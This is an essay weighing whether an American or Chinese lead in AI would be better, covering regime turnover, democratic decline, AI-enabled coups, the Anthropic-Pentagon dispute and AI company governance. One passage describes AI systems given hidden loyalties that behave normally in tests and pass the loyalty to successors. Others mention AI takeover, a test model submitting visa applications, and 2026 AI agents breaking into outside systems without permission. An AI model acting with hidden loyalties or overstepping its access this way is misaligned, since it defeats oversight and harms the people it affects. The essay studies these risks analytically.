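Japan's system of government changed twice during the reign of Emperor Hirohito. Politicians from elected parties led the country's cabinets in 1930, although the army and navy answered to the emperor. In 1932 naval officers murdered the prime minister, and the armed forces soon dominated the government. After Japan surrendered in 1945, American occupiers drafted a constitution that renounced war and gave power to an elected parliament.

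The Soviet Union changed without losing a world war. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, loosened censorship, allowed contested elections and let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. He wanted to save Soviet socialism, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. Russia then had competitive elections and a fairly free press for some years. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, and Russia is now one of the least democratic countries in the world. A forecaster in 1992 could easily have expected Russia's new freedoms to last.

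China's Communist regime kept all its power between 1976 and 1992 but gave up much of its economic doctrine. Within a month of Mao's death in 1976, his successors arrested his widow and three of her allies, who had led the radical wing of the party. From 1978, under Deng Xiaoping, the party let farmers sell crops for profit and opened the country to foreign trade. In 1989 the army killed protesters in Beijing, and market reform stalled until Deng revived it with a tour of southern China in 1992.

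Britain also has no entries in the table, but it gave up most of an empire of several hundred million people in the twenty years after 1945. Counting regime changes misses changes like this, which may matter just as much for the far future. It also treats all regime changes alike, although some did far more than others to make it possible to correct mistakes later.

### How long democracies and autocracies last

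An average over eight countries may be a poor guide to a country as rich as the United States. In *Democracy and Development*, Adam Przeworski and his co-authors found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell if its income per person was higher than Argentina's in 1975. They also argued that wealth helps democracies survive but doesn't make dictatorships more likely to democratise. China is now richer per person than Argentina was in 1975, and its government has become no more democratic.

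Older democracies also fall less often. The political scientist Milan Svolik has suggested that this is partly due to selection. Some democracies are consolidated and face hardly any risk, while others remain fragile and tend to fall early, so most of the old ones are consolidated. On this view, America's long record is good evidence that its democracy is safe, but a fragile democracy could also have lasted this long by luck.

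Hungary shows that wealth does not always protect democracy. It is far richer than Argentina was in 1975, but V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds elections but the opposition has no fair chance. It became one gradually, as an elected leader weakened the checks on his own power. Przeworski's data end in 1990, before this way of losing a democracy became common.

Autocracy usually continues after a dictator loses power. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. So fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Judging by these figures, another Communist leader would probably replace Xi Jinping if he died tomorrow.

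Democracy has followed the fall of authoritarian regimes more often since the end of the Cold War. But it seems less likely to follow when the ruler had wide personal control over policy, or when force or violence ended the regime. Geddes and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. If it holds, Xi's concentration of personal power makes democracy less likely to follow if the Chinese Communist Party falls.

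We also know little about when regimes will fall. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) reviewed two decades of research and found strong evidence for only a couple of general claims: democracy is more common in more developed countries, and regime changes of all kinds are more common in economic downturns. A crisis can replace one dictatorship with another without bringing democracy. Przeworski and his co-authors had concluded that economic crises don't destabilise dictatorships, but Geddes and colleagues point out that Przeworski's data show only that crises don't bring democracy.

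Regimes also change because rulers make mistakes. Treisman (2020) examined every democratisation since 1800 and concluded in *Democracy by mistake* that rulers deliberately chose to share or give up power in at most about a third of cases. In the rest, they made mistakes while trying to hold on to it. It is hard to predict when a particular ruler will make such a mistake, which is a good reason to forecast China's future from base rates rather than from a detailed story.

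### Where the United States and China stand now

V-Dem asks experts to rate each country on hundreds of features and combines many of their answers into an index of liberal democracy from 0 to 1. The index covers elections, free speech, the rule of law, and how well courts and legislatures can check the government. In 2025 France scored 0.80, Germany 0.78, Japan 0.73, Britain 0.69, Italy 0.64, the United States 0.57, Russia 0.06 and China 0.04. Germany, Japan and Italy, the main Axis powers in the Second World War, all scored higher than the United States.

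The American score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Donald Trump's first term and had risen to 0.79 by 2023. It then dropped to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 the country also went from 20th place to 51st out of 179, and V-Dem reclassified it from a liberal democracy to an "electoral democracy", which has free elections but weaker checks on the winners. According to Nord and colleagues, a fall of this size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

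Congress accounts for the largest part of the decline. V-Dem's measure of how well the legislature constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while the measure for courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The scores for elections didn't change because V-Dem updates most of them only in election years, so they still describe the 2024 election, which V-Dem considers free and fair.

Wike (2026), in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*, found that several other evaluations also recorded a decline in 2025. These evaluations aren't fully independent, however, because different experts may follow the same news and share political views. If most experts overestimate the danger, asking more of them won't correct the error.

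Some of V-Dem's critics on the American right dismiss it as "Soros-funded", though George Soros's foundation is one of many funders, along with Swedish institutions, the European Commission and the World Bank (Stelter, 2026, *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*). Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators make a more serious criticism in a commentary added to the 2026 report. They object to arbitrary cut-offs between categories, too little attention to uncertainty, and inflated language. They also think the report exaggerates the worldwide decline in democracy, since the scores of 175 out of 179 countries didn't change significantly in 2025.

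They accept that the American score fell, and they call the fall the largest in a single year in the country's history. But their point about uncertainty applies to America's rank. The American score has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and a change of that size in either direction would put the country anywhere from about 42nd to about 61st. China would rank near the bottom under any reasonable scoring.

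Nord and colleagues report that roughly 70% of declines like this in the current worldwide wave have reversed, often after an election. But a reversal may be incomplete or short-lived. Poland changed course after its 2023 election but still scores lower than it did in 2015, and Zambia recovered in 2022 but had become an autocracy again by 2025.

### How turnover shrinks the gap

A simple model turns these rates into an estimate of how much of today's difference will last. It has two states, democracy and autocracy. Suppose that democracies fail at a rate a each year and autocracies democratise at a rate b, in both countries alike. If p is the chance that a country is a democracy, then p changes each year by

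dp/dt = b(1 − p) − ap

The first term is the chance of becoming a democracy and the second is the chance of ceasing to be one. Subtracting China's equation from America's cancels the b that stands alone, which leaves a gap that shrinks at the rate a + b:

gap after t years = gap today × e^(−(a+b)t)

The list of great powers gives rough values for the rates. Four democracies failed in about 650 years of democracy, or 0.6% a year, and six autocracies democratised in about 350 years of autocracy, or 1.7% a year. If we round these rates to 0.5% for *a* and 1.5% for *b*, 82% of the gap remains after 10 years and 37% after 50.

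If America is a democracy today and China isn't, the chances of being a democracy after 10 years are about 95% for America and 14% for China. After 50 years they are 84% and 47%.

The first colleague valued the analyst's policy at +0.0048 because he thought the American future was better by 0.3. Suppose he thinks so only because America is a democracy, and what matters is which countries are democracies when lock-in becomes possible. The policy is then worth +0.0039 if lock-in becomes possible in 10 years, and +0.0018 if it takes 50. The extra risk of catastrophe that would cancel the benefit falls from 0.56 percentage points to 0.46 in the 10-year case and 0.20 in the 50-year case.

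In this model, regime turnover weakens the case for an American lead but can't reverse it, because a country that starts as a democracy always remains at least slightly more likely to be one than a country that doesn't.

The sign can change if the rates differ between the countries. If American democracy had a 5% chance of failing each year, ten times the rate above, and everything else stayed the same, it would still take about 30 years for China to become the likelier democracy. Someone who thinks turnover favours China over a shorter period has to believe either that American democracy is in extreme danger or that China is close to democratising.

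The figure for b is probably too high for China, because five of the six democratisations followed a world war. Excluding all changes that followed a world war leaves three democracies that failed and one autocracy that democratised, which lowers the rates to about 0.5% and 0.3% a year. At those rates, 93% of the gap remains after 10 years and 69% after 50. All these rates rest on very few events. Even if the world had not changed since 1900, four failures in 650 years would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 1.6% a year.

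The model also treats every democracy as equally good, so it doesn't capture the recent American decline. If China's score was about the same in 2023 as now, the gap between the US and China on V-Dem's index fell from about 0.75 to 0.53 in two years. In the model, the gap between their probabilities of being democracies would take about 17 years to shrink by the same proportion. An index score isn't a probability, but the comparison suggests that the quality of a democracy can change much faster than its classification.

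### When the past is a poor guide

AI could make political change much faster. If it puts many people out of work or causes a financial crisis, the evidence on downturns suggests that governments of all kinds would be in more danger. Politics probably wouldn't speed up tenfold even if technology did, because elections follow a calendar and voters and rulers don't age any faster. If politics did speed up that much, five years would bring as much turnover as fifty did before, and only 37% of the gap would remain.

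AI could also stop regimes from changing, by replacing soldiers who might refuse orders and by giving rulers advice that prevents many of the mistakes Treisman describes. If that makes autocracies permanent, b falls to zero. Democracies might still fail at 0.5% a year, because an elected leader could use the same tools to stay in office.

In that case 78% of the gap remains after 50 years, about twice as much as before. This seems to strengthen the case for an American lead, but the gap now closes only because America may become an autocracy too. After 200 years, America has a 37% chance of still being a democracy, and China has no chance of becoming one. Waiting is then dangerous whichever country leads. If AI instead made democracies permanent as well, the gap would never close, and today's comparison between the two governments would be as relevant in a century as it is now.

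Many people who want an American lead expect the decisive period to come within a few years. That would leave little time for turnover, and in the model about 90% of the gap remains after five years. But the model's annual rate spreads the risk of turnover evenly across years, while real political changes tend to come at particular moments. Americans elect a new Congress in November 2026 and a president in November 2028. The Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in 2027, when Xi will be 74 and may start another term or begin to prepare a successor.

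Nord and colleagues find that when a democracy in decline recovers, the first election cycle is often decisive. The next few years may therefore reveal more about American democracy than a typical few years would. The government's use of AI may also change in that time, even if the regime survives. A president who takes office in January 2029 could inherit an AI lead that the analyst helped build under someone else, and the analyst would have had to judge her policy before knowing who would inherit it.

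## If a country wins, who inside it holds control?

An American lead would put the best AI systems in America, but it would not determine whose instructions they follow. The controller could be the president, a security agency, the head of a company or a few of the engineers who trained the system. In China it could be the Communist Party's leadership as a group, Xi Jinping alone, or someone who ousts him. These people might want very different futures, so qA and qB are averages over everyone who might end up in charge.

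### How AI could make a coup easier

Nobody can seize a country alone today. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, which machines that simply followed his orders would not have done. Lawmakers got into the building and voted against the decree within hours, and Yoon later lost his office.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could let a small group seize power without the help of soldiers, police and officials. As AI systems take over these people's work, a head of government could have the systems obey him instead of the law. Each replacement might look like an ordinary purchase, but together they would remove the people who could refuse his orders.

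Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. Someone who helps build an AI system could make it secretly serve him while it behaves normally in tests. Once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A few people at one company might then have influence in every agency that uses its systems.

The third danger is exclusive access. Executives or officials could keep for themselves AI systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. If AI progress speeds up sharply, a few months' head start for a group inside one organisation could matter as much as one country's lead of a few months over another.

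Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, discusses who might exploit these openings. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The elected leader has the easiest start, because he already lawfully commands the government and can dismantle those checks gradually, as Hungary's leader did without AI.

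No one has yet carried out a coup like this, and some versions would need many capable robots as well as advanced software. A plotter would also have to trust the AI completely, since no people would be left to restrain it, so the attempt could end with humans losing control altogether.

### Losing power without a coup

Citizens could also lose control of their government even if nobody tries to overthrow it. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives people leverage because they can refuse. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, this need contributed to the rise of democracy, because industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive, and AGI is likely to reverse the trend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that replacing human labour and thought can weaken voting and consumer choice, along with the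 less visible influence people have because institutions depend on them.

Oil-rich states give a rough idea of what might happen. A government funded by oil can tax its people lightly and ignore them, and many oil-rich states are autocracies. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Strong institutions may therefore survive a fall in citizens' economic importance. However, Norway still needed its people as soldiers, officials and workers, and a country with advanced AI might not.

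Chinese citizens also have bargaining power to lose. In late 2022 the government dropped its strict COVID controls soon after protests in many cities, although the controls were also failing and expensive. If neither government needed its people any more, both futures would get worse. America's would probably worsen more, because its advantage depends on citizens being able to correct their leaders.

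David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in another 80,000 Hours interview. He thinks that even if engineers can align AI to particular people or groups, civilisation might still drift towards something no one wants, such as growth for its own sake. In that case nobody would really be in control, and it would matter much less which country had won, as in the evolutionary future Assadi describes.

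### Does winning endanger the winner?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason against it. Americans who want to race assume superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage over every other state. But a system that could defeat China's armed forces would also give the few people in command of it a decisive advantage over the rest of America, making a successful coup far more likely.

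Katzke and Futerman think such a system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles takes time and public debate, while a race rewards speed and secrecy. They agree that a world dominated by America would be better than one dominated by China or Russia if America stayed a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would stay one after winning.

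Amadori and colleagues also think it unclear whether the winner of such a race could stay stable at home. Power over foreigners doesn't automatically bring power over citizens. Nuclear weapons gave American presidents an enormous advantage over most of the world but no way to rule Americans. Advanced AI might give a leader more power at home than nuclear weapons did, because it might be able to patrol streets, read people's messages and run ministries, none of which a bomb can do.

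### Who commands American AI now?

Private companies still train and own the leading American models. In late September 2026 several of their chief executives signed an accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking in unintended ways. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump calls it "morally binding".

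On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep America in the lead and is named after the president's preferred term for AI. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force answers to the president and his chief of staff.

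The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days (until mid-February 2027) to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. The Pentagon's technology chief will build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force may make accidents harder to hide, but a few presidential appointees will hear about them first.

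The Justice Department has its own task force, announced on 5 November, to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or seek charges. Advance notice could prevent duplicated work, or help an administration protect friendly companies and pursue unfriendly ones.

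The sharpest dispute is over military use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in 2025, but wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. On 3 March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from Pentagon contracts.

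Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that the Pentagon had misused one of the laws and had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under the other law. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

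Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission, even though Anthropic had no hostile intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

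The democratic case for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect the government and can remove it. They never gave a company a veto over military operations, and its executives may answer to hardly anyone. The danger is that if the government can drop any supplier that sets limits, it will be left with only those willing to work without them.

### Would American checks hold?

The California ruling came less than six months after the Pentagon's decision, so courts can still stop the government fairly quickly. But the appeals court resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake, and a bid for superintelligence would involve national security at every step. Courts also rely on others to carry out their rulings.

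Elections are another check. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, gives early counts of at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, and expects investigations after the new members take office in January. A weaker Congress accounted for the largest part of America's recent decline on V-Dem's index, so the Democrats' win could reverse some of that decline. Congress can demand documents and refuse funding, but it doesn't command the AI systems, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

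Competition between companies makes exclusive access less likely. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's best model matched Anthropic's on one index and trailed it by three points on another. An intelligence explosion could end this rough equality. Competition also restrains each company but does little to restrain a president who can buy from all of them.

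The most direct remedy is AI that refuses illegal orders from anyone, which would restore the risk of refusal that coup plotters face today. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so it could in principle accept such systems, but it treated Claude's refusals as a danger. During a struggle for power, both sides would also claim to be acting lawfully. And the law may permit too much, as in Amodei's example of the government recording every conversation held in public.

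Together, these checks look better suited to stopping a company or a general from seizing control suddenly than to stopping an elected president from taking it gradually.

### The party and Chinese companies

Companies also build China's leading models, but the party can easily overrule them. Chinese law requires companies to support party organisations among their staff and to assist the intelligence services. In 2020, after the billionaire Jack Ma criticised financial regulators, the government halted the record share sale of his company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. The next year, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have had little chance of winning a lawsuit against the army.

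We can therefore predict who would end up in control better if China wins than if the United States does. In China it would very probably be the party's leadership, but that group could become much smaller. Xi still depends on generals and officials, and he doesn't seem to trust them. In 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. With AI soldiers and officials loyal only to him, Xi or a successor would no longer need the rest of the party.

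### When capture would reverse the sign

Suppose someone might capture America's government before lock-in. If r is the chance of capture, qD the value of the future if democracy survives and qK its value after a capture, then

qA = (1 − r)·qD + r·qK

If both countries are equally likely to avoid catastrophe, China is the better controller only when qA falls below qB, which means that

r > (qD − qB) / (qD − qK)

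The first colleague valued the American future at 1 and the Chinese one at 0.7. If a captured America would also be worth 0.7, capture can shrink his gap but can't reverse it. With a 40% chance of capture, qA is 0.88 and the analyst's policy is worth +0.0029 instead of +0.0048. For China to be the better controller, a captured America would have to be worse than China, and capture would have to be likely enough:

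| Value of a captured America | Chance of capture above which China is better |
|---|---|
| 0.7 (same as China) | none |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| −1 | 15% |

Democracy has failed in the great powers at a rate of about 0.5% a year. At that rate, American democracy has roughly a 5% chance of failing within ten years. Someone who thinks the risk of capture makes an American win worse than a win by the party must therefore expect AI to make capture several times more likely, and must also expect an American usurper to be worse than the party.

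One reason to expect a worse ruler is the kind of person who seizes power. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, shares MacAskill's worry that such people are unusually likely to be psychopathic or sadistic, and adds that some may want revenge. Xi, by contrast, rose through the party over decades and had to satisfy other powerful people on the way. A new dictator might also need terror to subdue millions of people used to freedom.

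But party politics can reward ruthlessness too, and AI could free a Chinese leader from his colleagues just as it could free an American president from Congress. The fair comparison would then be between two unchecked rulers. Bayesian Investor and Davidson both argue that a secure ruler gains little by hurting people, which could apply to either. An American usurper might leave more of the old freedoms in place, but a ruler's character, which nobody can predict, would probably matter more than his country.

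Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, because developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in people. He calls this a rough note and concedes that if an AI seized power, its training must have at least partly failed. He also expects future training to reward getting tasks done more than kindness. If he is still right, some human takeovers belong below 0 on the analyst's scale, where 0 is loss of control to AI. That favours whichever country is more likely to avoid having a leader who uses AI to rule the world alone. It doesn't in itself favour China, because a Chinese leader who did this would also belong below 0.

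Even if a captured America would be no worse than China, the analyst's policy could still do harm by making capture more likely. If America's chance of control is 50% after the push, then with the first colleague's numbers, raising the chance of capture from zero to 4% would cancel the whole benefit. Export controls that slow Chinese laboratories need not raise the chance of capture, but merging the American laboratories into one secret project under the president easily could.

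## Can one AI company be judged more trustworthy than another?

Many engineers choose an employer partly by which company they trust to handle advanced AI, and some donors and investors decide whom to fund the same way. They can see only how a company behaves now, while it still needs customers and fears regulators. They have to guess from that how it would behave with more power than any company has ever had. Even if a government took control before then, the company's choices about whom its models obey might remain in effect.

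### What would count as evidence

In the analyst's formula, a careful company raises s, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a company with good aims raises q, the value of the future afterwards. Safety tests mostly provide evidence about s. A model that does exactly what its owners ask could pass every test and still serve a tyrant, so we need other evidence to judge q, such as who owns the company, who can dismiss its leaders and how those leaders treat people who get in their way.

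Mission statements tell us very little. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they work for the benefit of humanity, and a company with worse aims would say the same. Promises are more useful, but only when they are expensive to keep. Suppose someone gives even odds that a company would use great power well. If 95% of good companies and 90% of bad ones would publish a safety policy, seeing one raises the chance that this company is good to only 51%. Now suppose that keeping a promise would lose the company a large contract, and that 60% of good companies would keep it but only 10% of bad ones. If the company keeps it, the chance rises to 86%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 31%. (These percentages are invented.)

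Such expensive tests are rare. The clearest so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company lost business rather than drop its limits on military use. That counts in its favour, although many of its staff and customers probably liked the stand.

### What the companies promised

The table lists commitments the companies made in their own policies and announcements, and what happened to each one. The entries on pausing at Google DeepMind and Meta come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating by outside experts based on evidence up to 3 June.

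| Company | Commitment | Later change | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015: develop AI as a non-profit | 2019: adds a profit-making arm with capped returns. October 2025: turns it into an uncapped public benefit corporation, still formally under the non-profit | In form |
| OpenAI | July 2023: devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligence | May 2024: disbands the team responsible | Apparently not |
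| OpenAI | December 2023: halt development of models that remain too dangerous | April 2025: may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | Weakened |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: removes the pledge | Dropped |
| Anthropic | September 2023: let an independent trust elect most of the board | 2026: the trust fills three of seven seats alone and needs consent for a fourth | Mostly |
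| Google DeepMind | June 2018: Google rules out AI for weapons | February 2025: Google removes the ban | Dropped |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: publishes a framework for dangerous capabilities | By June 2026: covers more risks, but has a weaker pledge to pause | Weakened |
| Meta | 2023: bar military use of its Llama models | November 2024: opens them to American defence agencies | Dropped |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a system if it can't reduce a critical risk | By June 2026: weakens its pledge to pause | Weakened |
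| xAI | 2023: register as a public benefit corporation | 2024: gives up that status | Dropped |
| xAI | May 2024: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | February 2025: publishes a draft. August 2025: publishes the full version | Late |

The companies dropped the same kinds of promises within a few years of each other, which suggests common pressures more than differences in character. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this system of voluntary promises is eroding before governments have built anything durable to replace it.

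Anthropic's pledge to pause was the most important of these promises. The company now argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, so it would not pause without a significant lead. That may well be right, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and the argument was just as good then. It had hoped that other companies and governments would follow its example, and they mostly didn't. The pledge lasted only until keeping it might have required a sacrifice, so it was never as demanding a test as it appeared.

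A company can also keep a promise that protects people less than outsiders assumed. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes reports linking Anthropic's technology to an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

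### Who can overrule the leaders?

OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it couldn't hold the company together without him. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a high price, and the company's collapse would have ruined the sale. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

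Altman's honesty came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, took the company to court, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. Altman admitted under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie", and five witnesses called him dishonest, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had never promised to stay a non-profit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its original purpose.

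The non-profit now owns about 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft 27%. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the non-profit as formally in control, but OpenAI as in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". A non-profit board that wanted to stop a profitable project would face the same staff and investors as in 2023, with far more money at stake.

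Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and designed a more elaborate arrangement. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. But the trust fills only three of the seven seats by itself, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Other shareholders elect three more, and the seven founders hold just over half of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, has to agree.

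The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly either. It would have to work through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, Zvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. In a crisis like OpenAI's, the staff would again decide the outcome.

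This design protects Anthropic's leaders from investors much better than it protects the public from Anthropic's leaders. Protection from investors is an advantage if the founders deserve trust. The design also spreads power among seven people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Musk. SpaceX had taken over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026.

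Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. The Future of Life Institute says it is still unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal safety group.

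Stock market listings add another pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI doesn't plan to list until next year (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, 2026). New shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders. But the company has committed roughly $900 billion to chips, data centres and other computing (TheWrap, *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*, 2026). It needs enormous sales to pay for them, so a long pause would be far more expensive now than in 2023.

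The choice between AI companies is also less clear-cut because some own shares in others. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and that Amazon owns close to 11%. These shares carry no general vote, but an engineer who leaves Google for Anthropic still works partly for Google's profit.

### A rival that was meant to be safer

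OpenAI began as an attempt to shift control to a more trustworthy developer. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't avoid developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this message and his idea of a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world.

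That summer he suggested that a group of five, including himself and Musk, govern it, and Musk agreed, according to The Decoder. Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind. In early 2016 he told another founder, Greg Brockman, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because its victory would mean one mind ruling the world.

Donors shared these worries. Musk gave OpenAI less than $45 million and others gave more than $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, promised $30 million over three years and got a board seat. It hoped mainly to influence how OpenAI handled safety.

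But donations couldn't match Google's spending. Musk wrote that the project should give up if it couldn't get billions of dollars a year. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, the research director, Ilya Sutskever, warned that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. Two years later OpenAI created its for-profit arm, and Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion.

In 2020 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over how it was handling safety, and founded Anthropic the next year. Jaan Tallinn, a longtime donor to work on AI risk, led its first large funding round. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google's management declared an emergency, and in early 2023 Microsoft's chief executive said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google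 dance. Anthropic released Claude in March, and a year later it had some of the best models in the world.

People who think OpenAI's founding helped can point out that Google had much of the talent and invented the design behind today's language models. Without OpenAI, Google might have reached advanced AI with no serious competitor and decided alone how to use it. Public chatbots also showed voters and politicians what was coming while the systems were still fairly weak. Anthropic published its policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google had their own within eight months. The companies might not have adopted these policies if the people most worried about AI had stayed out of the industry.

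On the other side, Google had built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT and chose not to release it. A dominant company that faced no threat could have kept waiting, but OpenAI took that option away. Anthropic then became another company that its rivals didn't want to fall behind. Competition first spread the safety policies and later weakened them, since several companies now make a pause depend on what their rivals do. Altman warned in November 2026 that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking.

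How much harm or good OpenAI did by releasing ChatGPT depends largely on how soon another company would have released something similar. If that would have happened within a few months, OpenAI did little harm by going first. It also did less good, because Google would have had a competitor anyway. The evidence that OpenAI sped up the AI race in late 2022 is strong, because Google changed its plans within weeks, but the benefits are harder to trace.

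A donor in 2016 could have applied the analyst's formula. Suppose the donations raised the chance that OpenAI rather than Google would control advanced AI by five percentage points, that each had an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that, if catastrophe was avoided, the future would be worth 0.85 under OpenAI and 0.80 under Google. The benefit would be 0.002, and raising the risk of catastrophe by about a quarter of a percentage point would cancel it. A donor who thought that a third or fourth serious competitor would make everyone hurry could easily have expected a larger increase in risk than that.

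No such estimate would have included Anthropic, which may turn out to be the most important result of those donations. The donors were also betting that OpenAI would stay better than Google. In July 2026, seven outside reviewers gave both companies a C.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each entered outside systems without permission. Since all four companies had such an incident, that fact alone doesn't show which is more trustworthy, but their responses might.

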